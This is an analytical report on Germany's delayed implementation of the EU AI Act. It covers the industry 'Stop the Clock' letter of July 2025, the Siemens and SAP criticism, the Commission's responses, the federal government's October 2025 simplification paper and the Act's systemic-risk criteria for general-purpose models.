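The Scholz government had planned to bring a law to cabinet in the first quarter of 2025. Its collapse explains why that did not happen, but it explains less of the later delay. The digital ministry dated its draft 11 September 2025, almost six weeks after the deadline, and consulted the federal states and associations until 10 October. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Germany's Implementation Act for the EU AI Act* (2025), the text was mostly the same as the previous government's draft, and the firm expected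 a short consultation. The cabinet nevertheless did not approve it until February 2026.

The federal government sent the bill to the Bundesrat on 13 February 2026 as especially urgent, and to the Bundestag on 9 March (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026). In the first debate, on 20 March, when his bill was more than seven months overdue, Wildberger described a founder from Munich whose first customer was an American company because the legal framework there was quicker and implementation simpler. "That must not happen to us," he said (Bundesregierung, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, 2026).

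In committee on 10 June 2026, the CDU/CSU and SPD voted for the bill, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The plenary passed it the next day, according to the Bundestag's notice to the Bundesrat (2026). The EU institutions had already agreed in May on amending the Act, which the Cypriot presidency listed among its achievements in the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 9 June 2026* (2026). The Bundesrat cleared the law in July, and it entered into force on 29 July 2026, four days short of a year after the deadline, according to Schäfer's *Bundesnetzagentur* on the technology site ComputerBase.

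The law makes the Federal Network Agency the main authority, but only partly fulfils the coalition's promise of undivided supervision. Authorities that already check products such as lifts remain responsible for the AI in those products. The financial regulator BaFin covers financial services, and the federal states supervise their own public bodies. In its bill, the government estimated the yearly cost to public administration at about €49 million, with about two-thirds falling on the states and municipalities. The internet industry association eco (2026) welcomed the agency's central role but objected that its new coordination centre cannot give instructions to the other authorities.

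General-purpose models stay with the AI Office, as the law professor Philipp Hacker pointed out in the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, so Germany's delay did not affect their providers. Companies with high-risk systems faced another year without a German supervisor formally in charge, and no German authority had the legal mandate to approve would-be certifiers under the Act. Manufacturers that needed an outside certifier therefore had to wait for Germany to grant that mandate, as well as for the standards committees to finish their work.

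## The company leaders' appeals of July 2025

In an open letter of 3 July 2025, executives from across Europe, many of them German, asked the Commission to pause both the general-purpose model rules and the high-risk rules for two years. The Commission rejected a general pause the next day. Less than two weeks after the letter, the heads of Siemens and SAP, two of Germany's most valuable companies, told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ) that they wanted the law itself rewritten. In November the Commission did propose postponing the high-risk rules.

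### The letter of 3 July

The EU AI Champions Initiative organised the letter and published it under the heading "Stop the Clock". The coalition started at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 with more than 60 companies and now claims over 110 supporting organisations. Its leader is General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that has invested in the French model developer Mistral. The coalition's stated aim is to speed up the use of AI in established European industries, and its supporters include companies that buy AI and companies that sell it.

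The signatories wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Commissioners Henna Virkkunen, Stéphane Séjourné and Valdis Dombrovskis. They asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" before the Act's key obligations began. It would cover the obligations for general-purpose models, due to begin a month later, and those for high-risk systems, which the signatories dated to August 2026. They did not ask to suspend the Act's bans on certain practices, which had applied since February.

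The signatories' general complaint was that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" were upsetting Europe's balance between regulation and innovation. They feared this would hold back European AI developers and keep other industries from using AI at the scale needed to compete globally. The letter contains no example of a project the Act had stopped and no estimate of costs. The signatories mentioned detailed proposals of their own but did not set them out.

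The company leaders were more specific about timing. They pointed out that guidelines and standards were still in development and that the code of practice for general-purpose models had not appeared. The Commission published the code within a week, so that complaint no longer applied. The short time left to study the code was a reason for a delay of a few months, but not of two years.

The signatories also wanted the pause to give the EU time to simplify the rules. They linked it to the "digital omnibus", the package of amendments to digital laws that the Commission was preparing. If the EU had changed the Act during the pause, companies would never have had to apply parts of the 2024 version.

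The signatories accepted that the EU should regulate AI. RCR Wireless noted in *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* that they never disputed the law's principles. Industry had taken a harder line before the Act was adopted. In 2023, more than 150 managers appealed to legislators to reconsider their plans for regulating AI, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*.

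### Who signed

Press reports give different totals. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported 44 companies. Heise online counted 46 "companies, forums and associations". Quinn, in *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*, counted 49 business leaders, and Pinsent Masons (2025), a law firm, counted 50. Agence Europe, in *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, reported "nearly 50".

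The counts differ mostly because some reports included associations. RCR Wireless printed an early list of 50 names, which has 46 companies besides the EU AI Champions Initiative itself, the European AI Forum, the German AI Association and the German Startup Association. The figure of 44 probably comes from an even earlier version, since the list kept growing. The initiative's website now shows 58 names, of which 52 are companies.

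Siemens Energy, which makes turbines and grid equipment, is on both lists, but Siemens is on neither. Christian Bruch, Siemens Energy's chief executive, signed for the company, which Siemens spun off in 2020 and which has separate management. Kroet, in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, and China Daily named Siemens as a signatory, most likely by shortening the energy company's name. The mistake matters because Siemens' chief executive said in the same month that a delay alone was not enough.

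At least 17 of the 52 companies have their headquarters in Germany. Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Siemens Energy and United Internet are the best known. The others include the software companies Celonis, Personio and Parloa, the coach operator Flix, the sugar producer Südzucker and the games and puzzle maker Ravensburger. The signatories included chief executives, such as Ola Källenius of Mercedes-Benz, and other executives, such as Grazia Vittadini, Lufthansa's board member for technology. RCR Wireless overlooked United Internet, the parent of the mobile operator 1&1, when it wrote that no telecoms company had signed.

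Few of the German signatories develop general-purpose models. Black Forest Labs, the clearest exception, signed the code of practice within a month of asking for a pause, as did Mistral, so both companies were evidently preparing to comply while lobbying for more time.

For most of the other signatories, the high-risk rules mattered more, though not equally. Personio sells personnel software, and AI that filters job applications is high-risk under Annex III. Ravensburger could come under the rules if it sold an AI toy that needed outside certification. Cars and aircraft fall under Section B of Annex I, so the Act applies only indirectly to Mercedes-Benz's vehicles and Lufthansa's planes. Both companies would still have duties if they used AI to select staff. The signatories asked for the same two-year delay in every case.

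If only the general-purpose rules had been paused, companies that buy models could have faced their own high-risk duties before they were entitled to their suppliers' documentation. This was the main drawback of such a pause for these companies. The letter avoided it by proposing to delay both sets of rules by two years, which would have kept the year between them.

### Busch and Klein ask for a different law

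Roland Busch of Siemens and Christian Klein of SAP gave a joint interview to the FAZ in mid-July. Busch called the AI Act one of the main reasons Europe was falling behind, according to Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025), which drew on a Reuters report. He also said he had declined to sign a recent letter calling for a delay because it did not go far enough. According to Osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants*, Busch saw no point in halting the process only to bring in a stricter version of the same law later, and wanted the EU to use the time for substantive changes.

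Reports differ on which letter Busch meant. Business Today attributes it to technology groups such as Alphabet and Meta. Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* mentions the appeal by 46 European chief executives but links Busch's refusal to a request from companies including Google and Meta. Osna.fm mentions only a letter from various industry representatives urging the Commission to pause the rules.

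The Alphabet and Meta version may refer to a June appeal by CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group whose members, Reuters reported, include Alphabet, Meta and Apple. But CCIA Europe (2025) made that appeal in its own name and addressed it to the EU's heads of state and government, so it is hard to see why anyone would have asked Busch to sign it. The letter of 3 July went to the Commission and was signed by European executives, which fits osna.fm's account better. That letter is the more likely candidate, but the reports do not confirm this.

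If Busch did mean that letter, he was closer to its signatories than he suggested, because they also wanted the EU to simplify the rules during the pause. But their central demand was the pause, and they left the changes for later, whereas Busch wanted a commitment to the changes.

He objected that the AI Act contradicts itself and overlaps with rules companies already follow. The overlap is real for a group like Siemens, whose subsidiary Siemens Healthineers makes medical scanners. A scanner that uses AI must satisfy both the EU's medical device law and the AI Act. Article 11 of the Act lets the manufacturer keep a single set of technical documents for both laws, but the manufacturer must still meet two sets of requirements.

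Busch used his harshest word, "toxic", to describe the Data Act's effect on digital business models. The Data Act is a separate EU regulation, so pausing the AI Act would not have changed it. Most of it began to apply in September 2025. It gives users of connected machines a right to the data those machines generate and to pass that data on to other firms. Manufacturers that want to sell services based on the data therefore lose some of their exclusive access to it. The Data Act also requires cloud providers to make it easier for customers to switch to a competitor, which affects software companies such as SAP.

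Much of the rest of the interview was also about data. Busch said that Europe had a "treasure trove of data" it could not yet use and that it did not lack computing capacity. Klein said that he had not seen any customer's AI project fail for lack of data centres. He warned against simply copying Stargate, the American programme to build data centres for large language models. Both wanted the EU to reform its data rules before it invested heavily in infrastructure. Their argument has little to do with either the general-purpose rules or the high-risk rules.

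The two men later signed an appeal that did ask for substantive changes. In 2026, while the EU institutions were negotiating the amendments to the Act, they joined the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral and Nokia in demanding a radical simplification of digital regulation, according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*. Airbus, ASML and Mistral had also signed the July 2025 letter.

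The postponement of the high-risk rules did not satisfy Busch. In late August 2026, a month after the amending law appeared, he told the newspaper Welt am Sonntag that the EU took perhaps two years to pass a law such as the AI Act or the Data Act. In that time, he said, AI models could have moved on six or eight times, as Südostschweiz reported in *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026). The AI Act actually took about three years. His point is an argument against writing detailed law for a fast-moving technology, but it does not support a pause, because a rule left unchanged and started two years later is two years further out of date when companies first have to apply it.

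### The Commission's refusal and the view from Berlin

On 4 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered the calls for a pause by telling journalists that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, according to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He said that Parliament and the Council had fixed the deadlines in law and that the Commission's job was to enforce them. *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (Foo, 2025) reported that several EU countries, as well as companies, had pressed for a pause, but did not name the countries.

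Regnier referred to "high risk models", and Agence Europe used a similar phrase in its report on the letter, but the Act's high-risk rules apply to AI systems, not to models.

His refusal applied only to the law as it stood. In the same answer he pointed to the simplification omnibus planned for later in the year, through which the Commission could propose changing that law. For general-purpose models, he offered flexibility only on when signatories would start to apply the code of practice, and he told Kroet they would still start well before enforcement began.

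The Commission had not decided whether to pause the high-risk rules. A journalist at the briefing cited a Politico interview from earlier that week, in which Virkkunen had reportedly said that she would decide in August, depending on the state of the standards, and that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. Regnier stood by Virkkunen's remarks but could not say when the standards would be ready. The journalist expected them in summer 2026. By Virkkunen's reasoning, companies would then have needed until summer 2027, a year after the legal deadline for sensitive uses.

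Heise online instead linked Virkkunen's decision to the code of practice, which would have made it a decision about general-purpose models. RCR Wireless reported that the decision depended on standards and guidelines, which fits the exchange at the briefing better.

Commission officials held to their July position into the autumn. On 22 September Yvo Volman, the Commission's director for data, told a European Parliament committee that there would be no "overall moratorium" on the Act, as Euronews reported in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). His statement did not rule out a partial postponement, which the Commission proposed two months later.

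The federal government did not adopt the companies' demand on general-purpose models, and in its July answer to the AfD it treated the August start date as settled. But Wildberger had been open to reviewing deadlines a month before the letter, so on the high-risk rules the signatories were supporting an idea already being considered in Berlin.

Siemens and SAP appear to have had more influence on the content of the rules. Kroet wrote in April 2026 that their case for revising the AI and data rules for large industrial companies had resonated with the German government. As evidence, she noted that Chancellor Friedrich Merz had recently backed simpler rules, especially for AI in industry, at the Hannover Messe trade fair. She cautioned that his support had so far consisted only of declarations.

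### The case against a pause

On 9 July, 52 experts, academics and organisations, including European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay or reopening of the Act. In its accompanying announcement, *Open letter* (2025), EDRi urged the Commission to focus on implementing and enforcing rules that contained "hard-won legal protections for people".

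EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) places the dispute in the wider simplification programme. The signatories noted that the Commission's first omnibus had drawn wide criticism for targeting environmental safeguards, and they feared that digital law would be treated the same way. They described the AI Act as an important part of the EU's protection of fundamental rights, consumers and safety.

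Both camps appealed to legal certainty but meant different things by it. Patrick Van Eecke, a lawyer at Cooley, told the Financial Times that the Act failed to give industry the certainty it most needed. Without standards or guidelines, a company does not know exactly what it must build. EDRi and its co-signatories meant that people and companies should be able to rely on a law once the EU has adopted it. A short delay to a fixed date could have improved the first kind of certainty while somewhat reducing the second. A two-year pause to rewrite the rules would have provided neither until the rewriting was finished.

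The opponents had good reason to treat delaying the Act and reopening it as one issue, since the company leaders had asked for the pause partly to change the rules. A delay can also have lasting effects, because the cut-off date for existing systems may move with the deadline. If it does, a job applicant rejected by recruitment software released during the extra period may lack the Act's protection well after the new deadline.

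The objection is less persuasive where standards are late. Enforcing vague requirements on time does not guarantee good protection if companies and authorities have no agreed way to test accuracy or robustness.

### What companies report about the burden

When Busch claimed that the Act holds Europe back, only its bans and a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI were in force. If the Act was already slowing companies down, this was mainly because they were anticipating later duties.

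The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned a study of companies' experience from Philipp Hacker, Robert Kilian and Jana Costas and published it in November 2025. They based it on 15 interviews in September and October and an October workshop with 15 participants. The interviewees came from companies of all sizes and from civil society organisations. The companies worked in banking, healthcare, manufacturing, technology, legal services and the car industry. Some developed AI systems, including general-purpose models, and others only used them.

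One participant answered in writing, and the interviews with the others lasted 38 to 55 minutes each. Two researchers then coded the transcripts by marking individual statements, grouping them into themes and combining the themes into broader findings. This method is good at revealing problems that researchers did not expect, but it does not measure how common or costly each problem is.

The companies broadly supported the Act's aims and its risk-based approach. Some valued having one EU-wide law instead of separate national ones, and some saw compliance as a competitive advantage. But when applying the law, they struggled to work out whether a system was high-risk, what they had to document, and who was responsible when several firms contributed to a product, and they complained that they had nobody to ask.

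Overlap between laws was a prominent complaint among interviewees, who described several layers of regulation with conflicting definitions, repeated reporting and poorly coordinated authorities. They also pointed to friction between the AI Act, which applies across all sectors, and product laws that already require risk management. These complaints support Busch's objection about overlap and fit the July letter's phrase about overlapping rules.

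The study does not rank burdens, so it does not show that other laws trouble companies more than the AI Act does. Several of the complaints concern the Act itself, including its documentation duties, the cost of compliance and the difficulty of classifying systems. Where the Act overlaps with another law, a change to either could bring relief to companies that must satisfy both, such as medical device makers.

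The interviews offer limited support for the central claim that regulation slows AI down. Participants described companies avoiding high-risk products, longer development times and sceptical investors. These are plausible effects of anticipating a law, but they are participants' perceptions. Hacker, Kilian and Costas did not compare investment or AI use in Europe with that in the United States, and they did not separate the Act's effect from other causes such as scarce capital or Europe's fragmented market. Their study therefore cannot show that the Act is a main reason why Europe is behind.

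The choice of participants is another reason for caution. The researchers selected them to obtain a range of views, not to form a representative sample. The German AI Association supported the study and gave the team access to its networks. Kilian had signed the July letter on the association's behalf four months before the study appeared. However, he and Hacker wrote the legal and policy chapters, while Costas was responsible for the interviews. By September, companies also knew that the Commission was preparing to amend the Act, which gave them a reason to stress its burdens.

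The study's proposals are closer to Busch's position than to a simple pause, because most concern the law's content. For AI in regulated products, Hacker and Kilian favoured moving from the approach of Annex I, Section A, where the Act applies directly, towards that of Section B, where the requirements are applied through each sector's own law. Heise online reported that the TÜV Association, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, opposed such a move during the 2026 negotiations, warning of a regulatory vacuum and a new patchwork of rules. Its members earn money from testing and certification, but the warning has substance, since a company that sells AI to several industries would have to follow several sets of sector rules.

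Hacker and Kilian suggested postponing the high-risk requirements. Their suggestions on deadlines also addressed the Act's transparency obligations, but not the start date of the general-purpose duties, which had begun to apply before the interviews.

Interviewees said that firms building on general-purpose models face unclear responsibilities, the passing of liability from one company to another, and dependence on large providers. For example, if a German software firm adapts a purchased language model to rank job applicants, it may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that entails, even though another company trained the model and knows far more about it. Article 25 of the Act sets out when responsibility shifts this way and what help the original provider of a system must give.

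Hacker and Kilian wanted clearer rules on such modifications and on cooperation between the companies involved. They also suggested a voluntary reference repository for general-purpose models, continuing review of the code of practice and, in the longer term, robust enforcement of the general-purpose rules. These measures would help a company that depends on a supplier's model more than a two-year delay would, since the supplier would not have to give it documentation during the delay.

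## The federal government's proposal paper of October 2025

On 23 October 2025, four weeks before the Commission presented its omnibus, Germany sent Brussels a paper of just over ten pages on simplifying EU digital law. The federal government asked for one more year before the high-risk rules apply, half the delay the company leaders had sought in July. It also asked for several changes to the Act's content. For general-purpose models, it wanted to revise the criteria for systemic risk. There are no reports that it asked to delay the general-purpose duties.

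### Whose paper it was

Sources differ on whether the paper came from the digital ministry or the federal government as a whole. Bertuzzi's *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act* (2025) described a "draft paper" from the ministry. The law firm Heuking's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) also credited the ministry and said it had set its own priorities. But heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reported that the Merz government had sent the list of proposals to the Commission and the Council after weeks of intensive negotiations among its members. Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2025) also called the paper a position paper of the German government.

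Official documents support the second description. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects member states' written remarks on the omnibus, and in it the German delegation refers to a position paper that "Germany submitted" on 23 October 2025. The federal government also called the paper its own in April 2026. In its reply to a Bundesrat resolution on AI regulation, *Stellungnahme der Bundesregierung zu der Entschließung des Bundesrates* (2026), it said it had used a position paper in October 2025 to call for deleting the fundamental rights impact assessment. Bertuzzi and heise online both list that request.

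The paper was therefore an agreed government position, probably drafted in the digital ministry. Bertuzzi may have seen an earlier version, because Germany had submitted the paper six days before the article appeared on 29 October.

The proposal paper is easy to confuse with a second German government paper of the same date, the *German proposal for simplification of the GDPR* (2025), which deals with the EU's data protection law. The interior ministry sent this second paper to Brussels as the government's wishes, and it runs to almost 20 pages, according to heise online's *Data Protection*. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Germany sets out two-stage plan to simplify EU’s data protection law* that Berlin wanted targeted changes through the omnibus first and a broader debate on reform later. The AI Act requests are all in the shorter proposal paper.

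Heise online does not say which ministries disagreed or over what. The justice ministry, whose responsibilities include fundamental rights, had an obvious reason to resist deleting a check on them, but there is no record that it did. The negotiations may explain why the paper was late. According to Heuking, the Commission's consultation on the omnibus had closed on 14 October, nine days before the paper's date.

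In the shorter paper, the government also proposed defining the scope of the Data Act more precisely and deleting entire parts of it, which partly addressed Roland Busch's July complaint. It wanted looser rules on cookie consent and a mandatory cost-benefit analysis before any new digital regulation. Its list of proposals for the AI Act was particularly long, according to heise online.

### One more year for the high-risk rules

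The government asked to postpone both groups of high-risk rules by a year, to August 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I. Heise online summarized the request as "2027 instead of 2026", which is correct only for the Annex III rules.

Karsten Wildberger had already given late technical standards as the main reason for a delay in June. In October the government also settled on a length for the delay, shorter than industry wanted. Bitkom's *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, also from October, called for at least 24 months because the association thought key standards were unlikely to be ready before December 2026. The BDI had asked for the same minimum in July, in *Simplifying the EU’s Digital Rulebook* (2025).

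If Bitkom's forecast was right, a one-year delay was rather short for Annex III. A firm selling recruitment software would have had about eight months between the last standards and the new deadline, less than the year Henna Virkkunen reportedly had in mind. Bitkom's two-year delay would have given the firm 20 months.

Manufacturers of Annex I products already had a later deadline. On the same forecast, they would have had eight months to apply the standards without a postponement and 20 months with the one the government proposed. Some of them also need an outside certifier, so they have more use for extra time than a software firm that assesses itself. Even so, the late standards were a stronger argument for postponing the earlier deadline than this one, and the government asked for one year in both cases.

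The delay would have most benefited developers of high-risk systems, especially those that had done little to prepare. It would also have given Germany more time to appoint its own supervisors. People subject to decisions made with the help of these systems would have waited a year longer for the Act's protection.

In November, the digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft (2025) co-signed an open letter against the Commission's omnibus plans, warning that they would at least postpone penalties for selling dangerous AI systems. The letter was not about the federal government's paper, but the objection applies to it too, because delaying the rules would also delay penalties for breaking them.

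### Deleting the fundamental rights impact assessment

Certain organisations that use high-risk systems, chiefly public bodies, banks and insurers, must carry out the assessment under Article 27, but the companies that develop the systems do not have to. For example, a job centre that wants to use software to help decide on benefits would have to describe how and how often it will use the software, which groups of people the software is likely to affect and what harm it could do them. The job centre would also have to plan for human oversight and decide what to do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would then have to send the results to the market surveillance authority.

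The government wanted to delete this duty without replacing it. In the April 2026 statement, it argued that the data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is sufficient. It added that this was essentially the European Parliament's position in the negotiations then under way.

Heise online expected the request to cause controversy, noting that discrimination had been a major concern when the EU wrote the Act. A system can learn discrimination from its training data and entrench it. Legislators had also worried about models from outside Europe built on values at odds with European ones.

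The fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act overlaps a good deal with the GDPR's data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires an assessment when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, including protection from discrimination. It also requires one when an organisation evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means and bases decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on the result. Most uses under Article 27 meet one of these tests. The AI Act already deals with duplication, because an organisation only needs to add what its data protection assessment doesn't cover.

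Deleting Article 27 would therefore have saved less work than it might seem and removed less protection than critics feared, but it would still have removed some. The GDPR requires an organisation to consult the data protection authority only if its assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce, whereas Article 27 requires it to report its results to the market surveillance authority in nearly every case. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in the EU database of high-risk systems. Without Article 27, supervisors would be less likely to spot a discriminatory system before someone complains about it.

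Germany was also relying on the GDPR, which it wanted to lighten. Heuking reported that Germany asked the Commission to consider exempting small and medium-sized companies from parts of the regulation. The conflict is limited because the exemption heise online describes was aimed at low-risk processing, and few of the organisations covered by Article 27 are small businesses.

Other duties in the Act also protect against discrimination. The developer of a high-risk system must examine its training data for bias and take measures against it, and the German government is not reported to have asked to change this duty. But a developer cannot foresee exactly how a particular authority will use the system. Software that worked well when tested on one population may treat people unfairly in a city with a different one, and the local assessment is meant to catch this.

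Manufacturers would have gained almost nothing from the deletion, since Article 27 does not apply to AI in regulated products. The savings would have gone mainly to public administration, banks and insurers. The government said in April 2026 that its proposals for the Act were meant to make companies more competitive without lowering the level of protection. For Article 27, the gain in competitiveness looks small, and the level of protection would stay the same only if early notice to the supervisor adds nothing.

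### Research under real conditions

Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to AI developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The second exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions, and the government wanted to change that.

According to Heuking, the reason is to promote competition and research instead of blocking market access with too many rules. Companies and institutes often cannot tell from laboratory tests whether a system works. For example, a hospital that develops software to sort emergency patients by urgency eventually has to try it in a busy emergency department.

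Article 60 of the Act already allows such trials for Annex III systems, under certain conditions. The developer must submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. In most countries, approval counts as given if the authority does not answer within 30 days. A test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to another six. Participants must generally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them.

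Article 60 of the Act, which covers testing under real conditions, did not apply to Annex I products. A machine builder could run such tests only within a regulatory sandbox, a programme supervised by an authority, or under the law for its own sector. The federal government had a good case for changing this. But legislators could close the gap by extending Article 60 to these products, which would keep the approval and consent requirements that an exemption from the Act would remove.

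Heise online objected that the change could completely erode the Act. It argued that training an AI model is always research and development, and that the exemption is open to companies as well as research institutions. Whether this is right depends on what the government meant by real-world use. If the government meant only tests before a product is sold, the objection goes too far, because training a model already falls under the exemption and the duties still begin when the company puts the product on the market. If it meant ordinary use that also has a research purpose, a company could keep a system in operation for years under the exemption by describing it as research.

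Even under the narrower version, an employer could test recruitment software on real applicants without asking them or telling an authority. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects is harmed just as much as if the employer were using it routinely.

### Lighter duties for small and medium-sized firms

The developer of a high-risk system needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data handling and dealing with errors after sale. Article 63 simplifies parts of this duty for microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or balance sheet total. The government wanted to extend this simplification to all small and medium-sized companies, which have up to 249 employees and usually up to €50 million in turnover.

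The argument for extending the existing relief to more small firms is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on them than on large firms. A start-up with 15 employees is too big for the relief but is unlikely to have a compliance department. The European AI Forum (2025), an industry association, also called for measures to help European start-ups and smaller companies, and listed the AI Act's timeline and implementation first among the problems they face.

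According to heise online, the change would exempt 99 percent of companies in the EU from many of the Act's obligations. The percentage is correct as a share of all companies, but it makes the request sound much broader than it was. The great majority of those companies are microenterprises, which already had the relief, and most of them do not develop high-risk AI. Those that do would still have to comply with the rest of the Act, because Article 63 explicitly preserves their other duties, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

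The simplification is also modest. The Act already requires the quality management system to be proportionate to the company's size, lets smaller firms use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and sets lower maximum fines for them than for large firms.

Heise online's other, stronger objection is that a digital company can affect many people with few employees and a low turnover, so its size is a poor guide to the harm its product can do. Twelve programmers, for example, can sell the same applicant-ranking software to hundreds of employers. A firm with 200 employees can also afford proper procedures that a firm with nine cannot, but the federal government's request would have treated them alike. Simplifying only the paperwork and keeping the procedures for finding and correcting faults could limit this weakness.

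### Common definitions

The government also asked for consistent terms across EU laws. It pointed out that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation define some terms differently. According to heise online, the government's examples included placing a product on the market and the necessary safety measures.

Such differences can decide whether a product is high-risk. Under the AI Act, a part counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, even if it wasn't designed for safety. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component is a part that is intended to perform a safety function and is sold separately. The maker of an industrial robot may therefore have to classify the same software twice and reach different answers.

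Manufacturers that fall under several laws would gain most from common definitions, and the request for them drew less criticism than the government's other requests. But aligning two definitions usually means widening one or narrowing the other. If the EU adopted the machinery definition for the AI Act, some AI that can injure people when it fails would no longer be classified as high-risk. Table.Media summarised the government's aims as more clarity, less overlap and harmonised legislation, which leaves open which definition the EU should use.

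A related demand raises the same difficulty. The German government said in April 2026 that it had repeatedly asked for a revision of the guideline on what counts as an AI system. It wanted the guideline to state that the Act does not cover simple statistical models, such as linear or logistic regression. Banks have long used logistic regression to score borrowers. A clear rule would spare them much legal analysis, but being refused a loan affects a customer in the same way whichever method the bank used.

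### Conformity checks by existing bodies

Bertuzzi reported that the government wanted the bodies that already inspect regulated products to also check whether AI in those products complies with the AI Act. In April 2026 the government explained that these checks should follow each sector's usual procedures, partly to avoid bottlenecks at outside certifiers.

The Act already largely provides for this. The maker of a medical device or a lift follows the conformity procedure in the law for that product, and the certifier under that law may also examine the AI. The certifier must first show that it meets certain requirements of the AI Act, including having staff who know about AI systems and data. The dispute was therefore mostly about how existing certifiers get this additional approval and how long it takes.

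Manufacturers could keep their certifier and go through a single procedure, and certifiers would have less paperwork. A shortage of certifiers was a realistic prospect in Germany, where no authority yet had the legal mandate to approve them under the Act.

Automatically recognising existing certifiers would be faster, but it risks approving some who lack the expertise to assess AI. An engineer who can judge whether a lift's brakes will hold does not necessarily know how to find a flaw in training data. A single application for both approvals would reduce the delay without lowering the standard.

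The industry association Bitkom went further, asking the EU to treat all the product laws in Section A of Annex I like those in Section B, where the Act applies only indirectly. Neither Bertuzzi nor heise online lists that demand among Berlin's October requests. Using existing certifiers would have meant fewer separate procedures for manufacturers, but the Act's requirements would still have applied to them directly.

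### No delay for general-purpose models

Heise online, which gives the fullest account of the paper, lists one request specifically about general-purpose models, to revise the systemic-risk criteria. It describes the one-year delay as applying only to Annexes I and III. Bertuzzi's summary refers more loosely to a one-year delay "to the EU AI Act", which could include the general-purpose duties, but it does not mention them.

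A German suggestion from the 2026 negotiations could cause similar confusion. In the Council of the EU document of March 2026, Ireland supports further discussion of a German idea to extend the deadline in Article 113(b), which also set the start date of the general-purpose duties. However, Ireland describes the idea as extra time for member states to set up their national supervision, or a standstill before the Commission holds them to account for being late. Germany had missed that deadline and so had its own interest in the change, which would not have benefited providers of general-purpose models.

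The research exemption is the only other request that might have affected the general-purpose model rules. Article 2 covers models as well as systems, so a broad exemption for real-world use could have let a developer release a general-purpose model as an experiment without meeting the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Nothing in the reports suggests that the government intended this, and the effect would have depended on the exemption's wording.

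## Berlin's request to change which models count as posing systemic risk

In its October 2025 paper, the federal government asked the EU to revise the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. According to heise online, it wanted the classification to consider more than computing power, but the article mentions no alternative criteria or figures. The change would not necessarily have made the law less strict, because some alternative criteria would remove models from the category and others would add them.

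German industry had made a similar request in July. In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, the BDI proposed making the code of practice more user-oriented, partly by revising the thresholds for systemic risk. The code's drafters could not have done that, because Article 51 of the Act sets the threshold.

### The present test

A model enters the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

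That definition compares a model with its competitors, so it is hard to apply without a measurement. Article 51 uses training compute, and a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to meet the definition.

When the Commission designates a model, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training;
- the quality or size of the training data;
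- the training compute, or indicators of it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do, including how autonomously it can act;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

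According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), only one of the Act's criteria for designating a model is connected to compute, though the number of parameters and the amount of data together largely determine it. The Commission can thus already look beyond compute when it designates a model case by case, but the automatic presumption of systemic risk depends only on compute.

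A developer can contest the presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its July 2025 guidelines, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for other reasons. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it disagrees, the duties apply from when the model reached the threshold.

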